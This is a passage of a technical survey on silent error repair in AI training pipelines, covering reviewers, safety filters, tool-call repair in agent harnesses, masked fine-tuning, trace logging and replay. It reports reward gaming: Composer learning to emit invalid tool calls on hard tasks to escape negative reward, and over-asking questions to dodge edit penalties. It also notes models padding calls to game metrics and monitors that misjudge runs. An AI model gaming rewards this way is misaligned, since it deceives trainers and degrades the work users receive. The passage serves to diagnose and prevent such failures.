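A solver trained this way therefore favours the text that leads to the best result after review, as Zeng and colleagues' generator did. Changing the optimiser does not remove the reviewer's influence on the solver as long as the optimiser still maximises the final reward. To remove that influence, a developer has to replace R_rev(x, y) with the first-pass score, the reward that y would have earned without repair. Q-learning on executed actions can ignore replacements only because some actions are executed unmodified. Both methods require some evidence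 of what the unrepaired output is worth.

A trainer could also store the reviewer's "28%" as if the solver had written it. This would correspond to the safe action tuple. The quadrotor results suggest caution here, since PPO did badly when its records contained actions from another source. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same text avoids this particular problem because it does not assume that the model generated its training examples. A penalty for repaired text would correspond to the adaption penalty.

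The analogy with robots is limited because the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover small problems, where a separate value is stored for every state and action, while a language model chooses from an enormous number of possible texts. The policy-gradient argument does not depend on those proofs. It requires only the identity behind Ben-Gal and Tong's result that shared reward follows the system gradient, and a reviewer that does not itself change with the solver's parameters.

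### When training through a filter costs nothing

If the filter is permanent, adapting to it may be what a developer wants. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner unaware of the filter can still perform as well as the best policy that never violates the safety rules. This result addresses a common worry that filters slow learning or lead to a worse final policy.

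They begin with the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system inside this set. A *perfect* filter φ then has to meet two conditions in every such state:

1. Whatever the learner proposes, the filter executes a safe action.
2. If the learner proposes a safe action, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The learner trains in a *filtered* version of the world, where proposing action a in state s earns r(s, φ(s, a)), the reward of the executed action. The training data is again the naive tuple, so the theorem applies directly to silent repair.

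Its central claim follows from comparing the two worlds. Every policy in the filtered world executes only safe actions, so none can outperform the best safe policy. The learner can also use that best safe policy, because the filter would pass all its actions through unchanged. The highest achievable reward is therefore the same in both worlds. If the learner comes within ε of the optimum in the filtered world, its executed actions come within ε of the best safe performance.

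Oh and colleagues also prove that the system stays safe throughout training, and that an algorithm which converges in ordinary environments with fixed rules and bounded rewards will also converge in the filtered one. The learner doesn't need penalties or any information about the filter. An override that wastes time or energy lowers the reward, which discourages the learner from triggering it, but the learner can keep triggering overrides that don't reduce its reward.

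The proof rests on several assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists, and the same filter runs in training and in deployment.
- All training episodes start in states from which the system can stay safe.
- The filter, the environment and the reward function do not change over time.
- The learning algorithm gets close to the optimum. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

The theorem guarantees the quality of the executed actions but does not constrain the proposals, so the filter must stay in place during deployment. In the grid world, a robot that always proposes north when it is below the wall is optimal in the filtered world, because the filter makes it move east. Without the filter, it would hit the wall every time.

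The researchers trained a simulated car to reach a goal among obstacles, or to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They could not compute a perfect filter for such a complex simulator, so they used learned approximations. One filter simulated whether the car could still stop safely after each proposed action. With this filter, the car had no safety violations during training across five random seeds. A second filter, which needed less computation, relied on a learned estimate of safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the car with the first filter also learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

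These results support keeping even an imperfect filter in the training loop. They do not test what the trained policies propose once the filter is removed, which the Snake experiment addresses.

Reviewers of text are usually far from meeting the two conditions for a perfect filter. In Tanveer's experiment, gpt-oss-20b met only the second, and self-review met neither. A reviewer that spoils some right answers can prevent the best achievable result, as can a filter that blocks safe actions. The theorem also assumes that the filter stays the same, but developers update their reviewers.

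As long as the safety filter stays fixed, training the model on the final reward still aims for the best result the two can produce together, even if the filter is imperfect. The further claim that this result is the best possible under the safety rules requires a perfect filter.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robots whose opponents look for weaknesses. They trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game in which a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this filter built into the environment, and kept the same filter during matches.

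In simulation, the robots won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods, including ones that penalise unsafe behaviour or limit its expected amount. When both players had the same role, they were also the hardest to exploit, measured by how well the strongest opponent in the tests did against each method. The researchers then tested the robots on real hardware against a human player.

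Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to such games. With perfect filters, if neither player can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The guarantee applies when the opponent also commits to safe play, and it applies to the policy and filter together, not to the policy alone.

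## Tool errors and discarded examples within one agent's run

A single agent can lose corrective feedback even when no reviewer or safety filter repairs its output. An agent acts through tool calls, short structured texts that name a tool, such as a file viewer, and give its arguments. A program called the harness runs each call and adds the result to the agent's context, the text the model reads before its next step. If the harness fixes a faulty call, or the agent notices the error and corrects it, a single score for the whole run gives little information about the faulty step.

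### Mended calls, retries and loose matches

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple functions for repairing faulty tool calls. The project collected runs by a large coding model to train smaller ones, and the large model often misused the file viewer. Some calls specified a range past the end of the file, such as lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file, and others gave the range as text instead of two numbers. The harness used the functions to clip each range to the length of the file and convert text to numbers. On 100 tasks, runs took an average of 62.5 turns with these repairs and 66.6 without them, while the share of usable runs barely changed (30% with repairs, 29% without).

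The large model receives the lines it asked for and no sign of an error. If the stored run keeps the original call, a smaller model trained on that run also learns to ask for line 381. This does no harm while the harness keeps clipping, but the same call fails in a stricter harness.

Code editors can be lenient in a similar way. Many agents change a file by quoting the lines to replace and supplying new ones. If the quoted lines contain spaces where the file has a tab, a strict editor rejects the edit with a message such as "No replacement was performed". A lenient editor ignores the difference and applies the edit, so the model gets no sign that it misquoted the file. A loose match can also occasionally change the wrong lines.

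A harness can also discard an unreadable output and retry. If 20% of outputs are unreadable and the harness allows three independent attempts, 0.8% of calls fail (0.2³). A log of each call's final result shows a 99.2% success rate, and the harness never adds the failed attempts to the model's context.

| Repair | What the model sees | What the trainer sees | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness mends the call | A normal result | The original or mended call, with the run's score | Any sign of the error |
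| Harness discards the output and retries | The accepted attempt | The accepted attempt, with the run's score | The failed attempts and their number |
| Editor accepts a loose match | A successful edit | The inexact edit, with the run's score | The mismatch with the file |
| Agent corrects itself | Its failed call and the error message | The whole run, with one score | Separate blame for the faulty step |

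The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from the code editor company Cursor, explains that some tools check arguments more strictly in training than in production, to encourage more precise calls. Users can then benefit from a lenient harness while the model still encounters its errors in training. The report does not measure how much this helps.

### When the trainer discards the error

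Cursor also trains Composer on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company serves a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours.

At first, the trainer discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to emit invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward. The team fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

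A calculation with illustrative numbers shows the incentive. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the trainer subtracts a baseline of 0.5, the average reward over all tasks. The table gives the average advantage of each choice.

| Chance of success | Real attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 80% | +0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

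On the hard task, training makes real attempts less likely. Examples with broken calls are discarded and cause no update, so broken calls gain some of the probability that real attempts lose. On the easy task, real attempts have a positive advantage, so the model keeps making them. If broken calls count as failures instead of being discarded, they are the worst choice on both tasks.

The loophole depends on the baseline. If the trainer compared several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does, the attempts it kept would have an average advantage of zero, so a broken call would gain nothing over them. But a user's request normally gets only one response, so training on real use rarely has several attempts to compare.

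Nobody repaired the broken calls, so this was not silent repair. In both cases, though, the model receives no penalty for broken calls, and repair can give it an even stronger incentive to make them. In the example, a repaired call in a successful run would have an advantage of +0.5, compared with 0 for a discarded call.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a subtler case. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking them. Editing rates would have fallen sharply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward function.

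Some trainers leave out runs that exceed a length limit, which raises the same problem. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites one study in which leaving them out made outputs grow too quickly and another in which it helped on some tasks. Cursor saw no benefit from it in small tests and kept the overlong runs in training.

### Recovered errors under a single score

When an agent corrects its own error, the error still reaches the trainer but has little effect on the score. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with Python and rewarded only the final answer. Among runs that ended in a right answer, the share of tool calls with errors fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

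Tool errors can become more common as accuracy improves. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on similar problems. Its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 55.1%, while the share of runs with at least one tool error rose from 30.0% to 38.4%. That share rose in four of their six combinations of model and task and fell in the other two.

A recovered error also stays in the context. To measure its effect, Wang, An and colleagues paused runs on household tasks in a text-based simulator and inserted failed actions that left the simulator's state unchanged. The agent then continued with the same number of actions remaining. One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points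 more.

Hiding errors from a model can lead it to make more of them. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), search agents made more faulty calls when the harness removed old error messages along with other old results. The error rate rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for a smaller model and from 20.4% to 24.6% for a larger one. A harness that silently repairs calls keeps error messages out of the context, but it also removes information that could prevent the next error.

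A developer can reward clean calls directly. Wang, An and colleagues compute two advantages for each run and mix them:

A = (1 − λ) · A_success + λ · A_tools.

A_success compares the run's final result with those of other runs on the same task, A_tools compares the share of tool calls that executed, and λ sets the weight of A_tools. If every run succeeds, A_success is zero for all of them, but A_tools is still higher for the runs with fewer errors. Adding A_tools raised accuracy and reduced the share of runs with errors in all six settings, compared with training on the final result alone. In the mathematics example, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 58.4% and the share of runs with errors fell from 38.4% to 28.5%. Every step in a run still gets the same advantage, so the method does not penalise the faulty call specifically.

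Shang and colleagues argue against adding penalties for tool errors to the reward because they can discourage exploration early in training, and because a model may exploit them, for example by adding easy, useless calls to raise its share of valid ones. They instead sample 32 runs per problem and train on 16, choosing half of the failed runs at random and half of the successful runs with a preference for those with fewer errors. With this method, tool errors in successful runs kept falling. The method also discards examples, but it avoids Composer's loophole because it filters only successful runs for errors. Errors can keep a successful run from getting a positive update, but they don't help a failed run avoid a negative one.

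Dividing advantages by their spread adds another risk. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* warns that the division greatly enlarges small differences in behaviour when every run in a group is equally correct, so Cursor does not do it. The method in *The Cost of Failure* relies on this division to learn from such groups, and only λ limits its effect.

### A hint at the faulty turn

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a single step. In its example, the model calls a tool that is not available:

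1. The model receives the error "Tool not found" and continues with valid calls. One error among hundreds of calls barely changes the final reward.
2. For training, Cursor inserts a short hint into the context of the faulty turn, such as "Reminder: Available tools…" followed by the list.
3. The model computes its probabilities for that turn with the hint in view. With the hint, the model acts as a teacher, giving the unavailable tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one.
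4. The model with the original context is the student. A distillation loss measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's, and the update moves them closer on that turn only.
5. Reinforcement learning on the final reward continues over the full run.

The student learns to make the better choice without the hint, which it will not have in later use. Cursor applied the method to several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication, but published no separate measurement of its effect. Composer 2.5 also trained on harder tasks and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so its overall improvement does not show how much the hints contributed.

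Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, tested a closely related method, SDPO. The model attempts a question x and receives feedback f, such as an error message or a successful attempt at the same question. With the feedback in view, it then recomputes the probabilities for its original attempt. Each possible next token v gets its own advantage:

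A(v) = log [π(v | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(v | x, earlier tokens)].

Suppose the student gives the unavailable tool a probability of 60% and a valid tool 30%, while the teacher gives them 2% and 90%. If each tool name is one token, SDPO's advantages are log(0.02/0.60) = −3.4 for the unavailable tool and log(0.90/0.30) = +1.1 for the valid one. GRPO gives every token of a run the same advantage. SDPO adds little computation because the teacher doesn't generate a new attempt.

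On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many generated attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. After five hours of training on a tool-use benchmark, SDPO scored 68.5% to GRPO's 67.7% with one model, but 62.1% to GRPO's 65.0% with another. The feedback in the tool-use test consisted of successful attempts rather than error messages, so the results provide little evidence about hints like Cursor's.

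The method can help only if the feedback improves the model's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) formally assumes that the model succeeds more often on average with feedback than without it. A list of available tools should easily meet this condition, but a vague criticism of a long plan may not.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the model on a complete corrected answer, whereas SDPO shows it which parts of its old attempt to change. The model writes the new answer after reading the feedback, and training makes that answer more likely when the model sees only the original question.

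Both approaches need feedback that points to the mistake. If a harness silently replaces an unavailable tool with a valid one, the run contains no "Tool not found" message to show which turn a hint belongs in.

### Fine-tuning on runs that contain mistakes

Developers often fine-tune a small model on successful runs by a larger one, and those runs usually contain errors that the larger model later corrected. Training the small model on every step teaches it those errors too. As *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) puts it, a passing final patch "does not redeem" faulty earlier steps when the model is trained to imitate every response.

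A developer can cut out the faulty steps, but the small model then never sees what a recovery responds to. *Masking* keeps the whole run in the context and excludes only the faulty steps from the loss:

loss = −Σ m_t · log π(step t | everything before it),

where m_t is 0 for a faulty step and 1 for any other. The small model reads the failed call and its error message, then learns to write the correction. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) used an early form of this loss, and *Let It Flow* (2025) applied the idea to a coding agent.

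*SWE-Mirror* (Wang, Zan and colleagues, 2025) compared all three options on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Masking beat both training on every step and cutting errors out, for two model sizes and at every amount of data tested, and its lead grew with more data. With 4,096 masked runs, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 35.6% of the issues, up from 6.2% before training.

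Tao and colleagues compared masking with training on every step. On the same benchmark, masking raised the share of solved issues from 40.2% to 42.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4% to 52.6% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These gains amount to 10 and 11 issues, so either could be due to chance. When the researchers did not train on easier tasks first, the gains from masking were slightly larger, at 2.4 and 3.0 points.

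In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) separated the value of seeing recoveries from the value of masking errors. Their agents write Python code to analyse satellite data. Each version trained on 1,200 runs from the same 12 tasks.

| Training runs | Accuracy, 4B model | Interactions with errors, 4B | Accuracy, 8B model | Interactions with errors, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
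| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| With recoveries, every step | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| With recoveries, errors masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Training only on error-free runs made errors more common. Adding runs with recoveries reduced them sharply, even when the model learned to imitate the mistakes in those runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the recoveries raised accuracy by 9.7 points, and masking the mistakes so it didn't learn them added another 1.7. The 9.7-point gain is harder to attribute to the recoveries alone, because the error-free runs used manually checked code while the runs with recoveries came from a larger model's own attempts. The masking comparison doesn't have this problem because both versions used identical runs.

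A developer still has to decide which errors to mask. Tao and colleagues find them by searching for error messages, but keep steps that reproduce a bug or run tests, since a failing test may be what the agent needed to see. *OriGent* (2026), which trains agents to design hardware, masks tool errors reported by the harness but keeps steps that trigger compiler or simulation failures, so that the model learns to diagnose them. Searching for error messages misses edits to the wrong file that raise no error, as well as calls that the harness has silently repaired.

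Excluding errors helps in fine-tuning, even though discarding them backfired for Composer. In fine-tuning, another model has already written the runs, so the small model cannot affect which steps the trainer excludes. Composer's own behaviour, by contrast, determined which examples the trainer dropped. Masking an error keeps the model from learning it but does not teach the model to avoid it.

### Recovery as a skill

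One reply to concerns about repaired errors is that agents will always make some mistakes, so learning to recover may matter more than learning to avoid every error. The benefit of seeing recoveries supports this view. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) found error messages in about nine out of ten runs by two versions of a coding agent, and between 25% and 29% of those runs still ended in a working patch. According to *Failure as a Process*, in 92% of successful runs the agent responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs.

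Reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability to recover from tool errors. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), two versions of a model continued from the same 191 points, each just after a failed tool call. The version trained with reinforcement learning corrected 41.4% of the errors with its next action, compared with 27.2% for the version without that training. Developers can also teach recovery directly. For *ReTerm* (2026), researchers saved the state of a small model's failed attempt and had a stronger model continue from there. They then trained the small model only on the stronger model's continuation, using about 10,000 such recoveries.

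None of these results requires rewarding the original mistake. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *FC-SWE*. Their coding agent submits a patch, and a program tests it. If the patch fails, the agent starts again from the original code, with the failed patch and the test output in its context. A failure followed by a success earns rewards of 0 and 1, so the failed patch keeps its own score. In a second version, both attempts receive the final result, so they earn 1 and 1, as in silent repair.

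With separate rewards, the agent solved 43.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 54.8% within two. With the shared reward, it solved 41.4% and 51.8%. The success rate of second attempts was also lower, at 17.7% instead of 20.4%. Rewarding the failed patch was therefore associated with worse first attempts and worse recovery, but the comparison used only one training run of each kind and one round of evaluation.

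Both versions also penalized invalid tool calls and badly formatted reasoning by setting the advantage of every token in such a message to −5, whatever the result of the run. When the researchers removed this penalty from the version with the shared reward, success during training fell from 76.6% to 2.3% within three steps. They did not test removing it from the version with separate rewards.

Recovery also seems to need its own training. After a failure, an agent trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded 15.7% of the time when it saw its failed patch and the test output, but 18.6% when it started afresh. The agent trained on recoveries did better with the feedback, succeeding 19.0% of the time, against 17.0% when it started afresh. It also solved more issues on the first attempt, 41.7% against the GRPO agent's 38.9%.

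These results depend on the benchmark's own tests, which show the agent that its patch failed and what went wrong. Agents in ordinary use often have no such tests. When a harness silently repairs a tool call, the model doesn't even see an error message, so it can't learn to avoid the error or recover from it.

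## Logs that keep the original mistake visible

In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem on infrastructure bugs that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The company's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to examine the mistakes users complained about.

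Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three more faults, this time in the coding agent Claude Code and related products. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. A new instruction to write briefly made the model's code worse. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Users' reports eventually led the company to all three faults.

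The later postmortem does not report that recovery hid these faults, but it shows how records can help diagnose them. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Separating the causes requires knowing which version of each component produced an answer. Anthropic still had the code changes that introduced the deletion bug, so it could run its automated reviewer on them again. When given the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

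### A record that survives the repair

A system can keep the evidence of a mistake by saving the solver's output before the reviewer changes it. For the coat question, a full record could look like this, with invented version numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The question and instructions exactly as the solver received them |
| Original output | "30%", with the solver's working |
| Verdict | Wrong |
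| Grounds | The second discount applies to the reduced price: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Source of the verdict | Reviewer; confirmed by the grader against the reference answer |
| Changed output | "28%" |
| Parts and versions | Solver 2.1 with prompt 7; reviewer 1.4 with prompt 3; harness 5.0; grader 1.2 |
| First-pass score | 0 |
| Final result | "28%", score 1 |
| Upstream model told? | No |

Developers often leave inputs out of logs because outputs seem more interesting. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects diagnosis in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They collected 220 failed runs by three agent systems and asked a diagnostic agent to name the step that caused each failure. It was right 30% of the time with complete traces and 19% without the inputs. When the researchers also removed the description of the system and its agents, accuracy fell to 17%.

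The source of the verdict matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected 18 right answers, and a log that stored its verdicts as facts would count all 18 as solver errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing automated attributions separately from those a person has signed. If the trace is not enough to decide a case, the case stays unresolved and the missing observation goes in the record. Leaving cases open can make the remaining attributions more reliable. An automated method in *VERSE* (2026) was right 95% of the time on the 45% of cases where its stated confidence exceeded 0.85.

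People can also disagree for good reasons. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that annotators make different assumptions about how an agent should have approached the task, so it records the share of annotators who blamed each step. A record for open-ended work therefore needs room for several verdicts and the reasons for each.

The list of parts has to include the harness as well as the models. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents directed by an orchestrator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, human annotators had blamed one of the other agents.

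The last field separates silent repair from a correction the upstream model could have used. "Told" could mean that the model received an error message during the run, or that the example later entered its training data, so a working system would probably need a separate entry for each.

### What tracing standards leave out

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. It records a run as a *trace*, made up of *spans* that each cover one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for the details of AI operations, so that different tools can read the same trace.

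| Needed for repairs | What the conventions provide |
|---|---|
| Input and original output | Message content, but only if the developer turns it on |
| Verdict | An evaluation label and score |
| Grounds | An explanation with the evaluation result |
| Changed output | The reviewer's own output, with no field marking it as a replacement |
| Parts and versions | Agent name, identifier and version; model requested and model used |
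| Final result | Can be stored as another evaluation |
| Upstream model told? | No field |

With message content turned on, a trace of the coat question would contain both "30%" and "28%", in separate spans. An engineer could work out what happened by reading them. A program that counts repairs would need a field recording that the second answer replaced the first because the first was wrong, and the agent conventions do not define one. Their error field covers operations that end in an error, such as a timeout, so it would not apply to the solver's call, which ended normally with a wrong answer.

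The listed settings include temperature and maximum output length but not reasoning effort, the setting behind one of the April faults. Developers can add their own fields, but other tools will not be able to interpret them. The standard may also add reasoning effort later. OpenTelemetry has moved its AI definitions to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, describes as still in development. As an alternative, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* provides a machine-readable format for replayable multi-agent traces and a program that checks whether a trace follows it.

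Leaving message content out of logs by default makes sense because it may contain private information. A log without content can still store the verdict, the type of error, the versions and whether the output changed. That is enough to count repairs, but not to check later whether the reviewer was right. A team could keep full content for a small random sample, with restricted access, and only the coded fields for everything else.

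### Why the flag rate is not the error rate

The share of answers flagged in a system's stored verdicts can differ from the solver's true error rate. In Tanveer's experiment, the true error rate was 48%, but gpt-oss-20b flagged 28% of the answers and self-review flagged 59% of the same answers.

Let R be the reviewer's recall, the share of wrong answers it flags, and F its false-flag rate, the share of right answers it flags. The flagged share f combines correct and false flags:

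f = p · R + (1 − p) · F.

Solving for the upstream error rate gives

p = (f − F) / (R − F).

| | gpt-oss-20b | Self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share f | 28% | 59% |
| Recall R | 27/48 = 56.3% | 41/48 = 85.4% |
| False-flag rate F | 1/52 = 1.9% | 18/52 = 34.6% |
| Error rate p | 0.261 / 0.544 = 48% | 0.244 / 0.508 = 48% |

The two estimates have to agree here because R and F come from the same 100 answers as f. The formula is useful when a team measures R and F on a graded sample and then applies them to new, ungraded answers. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

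The estimate of p is unreliable when R and F are close. Llama-3.1-8B flagged two of the 48 wrong answers and none of the right ones, so R − F is only 0.042. One extra flag among 100 answers would raise the estimate by 24 percentage points.

The estimate also goes wrong if R changes unnoticed. Suppose the solver still errs 48% of the time but its mistakes become subtler, so that gpt-oss-20b's recall falls from 56% to 40%. The flagged share drops to 20%. Using the old recall, the formula would give an error rate of 34%, and the solver would appear to have improved greatly when its error rate had not changed.

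Current judges make both kinds of error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested whether six frontier models could tell if a run had failed, and each one either flagged too many good runs or missed too many bad ones. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used a model to flag local errors in multi-agent runs and had two people audit 45 of those runs. Both auditors kept 64 of the 73 flags they reviewed (88%), but the audit also found 21 errors the model had missed. The 88% is the share of flags that were correct, which is a different measure from R and F and changes with the error rate.

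### Grading a sample of the original answers

To measure R and F, a team can grade a random sample of the solver's original answers and compare the grades with the reviewer's verdicts. The sample has to include answers the reviewer accepted, because grading only the flagged ones would have missed 21 of the 48 wrong answers in gpt-oss-20b's case.

The same sample gives p directly. The number of graded answers needed for a 95% margin of error m around a share q is roughly

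n = 1.96² · q(1 − q) / m².

Only wrong answers help to estimate R and only right ones help to estimate F, so the total depends on how often the solver errs. The table uses gpt-oss-20b's rates.

| Quantity | Margin | Graded answers, 48% wrong | Graded answers, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate p | ±5 points | 384 | 138 |
| Recall R (56%) | ±5 points | about 790 | about 3,800 |
| False-flag rate F (2%) | ±2 points | about 350 | about 200 |

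Measuring recall takes more grading than measuring the error rate, so the flag formula saves no grading if a team needs p only once. It helps when the team wants to track p every day, or separately for many kinds of question, and can assume R and F stay steady between checks. In the 48% case, a five-point error in R would shift the estimate of p by about four points.

Evaluators can score the stored original offline, by hand, with a test or against a reference answer. The user still gets the repaired answer, so the measurement harms nobody. A live bypass, in which the user receives the unrepaired output, is necessary only when quality has to be judged by what happens next, such as whether a customer returns with the same problem.

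A developer can calculate beforehand how many wrong answers a live bypass will let through to users. In the earlier example, where the solver errs 40% of the time and the reviewer fixes 95% of its mistakes, measuring p to within five percentage points takes about 370 cases. About 140 users would receive a wrong answer that the reviewer would have corrected. That may be tolerable for film recommendations, but not for drug doses, payments, deleted files or a robot moving towards a wall.

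### Replay when an error cannot go through

When skipping the repair in the live system is too dangerous, a team can replay the run in a copy of the system. The team restores the copy to its state just before the repair, lets the run continue with the original output, and grades the result. If the original output contains a faulty command that deletes files, for example, it deletes them only in the copy.

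The copy needs simulated services or stored responses so that it doesn't reach real services. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite work showing that agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat actions they already completed, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by recognising a repeated request, but a language model may word the request differently the second time, so the check can miss it.

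Replay is also noisy because models answer differently each time. To control for this, Huang and colleagues restarted each run twice from the same point, once with the original faulty step and once with a corrected one. Only 37% of the successful Magentic-One runs succeeded again when replayed unchanged. On one set of mathematics problems, 42% of failed runs succeeded on an unchanged replay. Without the unchanged replay, the researchers would have credited those successes to their correction.

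In four of the seven systems tested, correcting one local error rescued an additional 23% to 46% of failed runs compared with the control. In the other three, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

Replay can also measure repair before a natural mistake occurs. *VERSE* inserted single faults of 15 kinds into 297 solved runs and replayed them, which gave 3,868 usable tests. The share of runs that still succeed estimates the repair rate for each kind of fault. With two faults inserted at once, 81% of runs failed, more than with either fault alone. A repair rate measured on isolated mistakes may therefore be too high for a solver that makes several in one run.

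### A pipeline that grades every stage

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, built a system that keeps every stage's answer. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor reads the proposal and gives its own answer, and a critic reads both and gives the final answer. A program compares all three with the reference answer and flags each repair and each case of harm, where a stage makes a right answer wrong.

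Barrak tested eight ways of assigning GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the three roles on three sets of questions. The published repair rates look low, between 1% and 10%, because they divide by all cases, including those with nothing to repair. Although the paper describes the rates as aggregated over all experiments, they match whole-number counts for a single set, AGIEval, which consists of questions from standardised exams. Those counts also add up exactly to the published final accuracies. They make it possible to calculate repair and damage rates for each stage over 2,104 runs:

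| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) |

The pipeline started with 377 wrong answers and ended with 228. Its log has an origin field that records the earliest stage whose mistake was still unrepaired at the end. If the final answer is right, the field is set to "none". At least 149 of the planner's 377 mistakes (40%) ended in a right answer, so a developer who used only the origin field would miss them. The log records these mistakes in separate repair flags.

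Barrak also reports large gains over a simple pipeline that passes along only the question and the current answer. Accuracy on AGIEval rose from 57% to 77% with GPT-4o in all three roles, and accuracy on a set of programming questions rose from 61% to 98% with Claude in all three roles. On logic questions, accuracy never changed by more than four points.

Claude answered 54% of the programming questions correctly on its own, but 96% as the planner, before any other stage had seen its answer. The difference probably comes from the prompt or the answer format rather than from record-keeping. Gemini alone scored 99% on these questions, as did the best pipelines. The recorded pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and took up to ten times as long, mostly because they ran three stages rather than because they stored the answers.

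The flags also require a reference answer for every question. Without one, each stage's answer has to be checked some other way, and any errors in that check carry over to the flags.

### Naming the agent and step behind a failure

Most research on diagnosing agent systems works backwards from a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced automated failure attribution, in which a model reads the log of a failed run and names the responsible agent and step. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

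In that study, the best method for naming the right agent succeeded 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step succeeded 14.2% of the time. Results have improved since. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared recent systems on four benchmarks in October 2026. The table gives the best score in each column, and these scores often come from different systems.

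| Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| TraceElephant (the benchmark from Chen, Wang and colleagues) | 70.8% | 38.4% |

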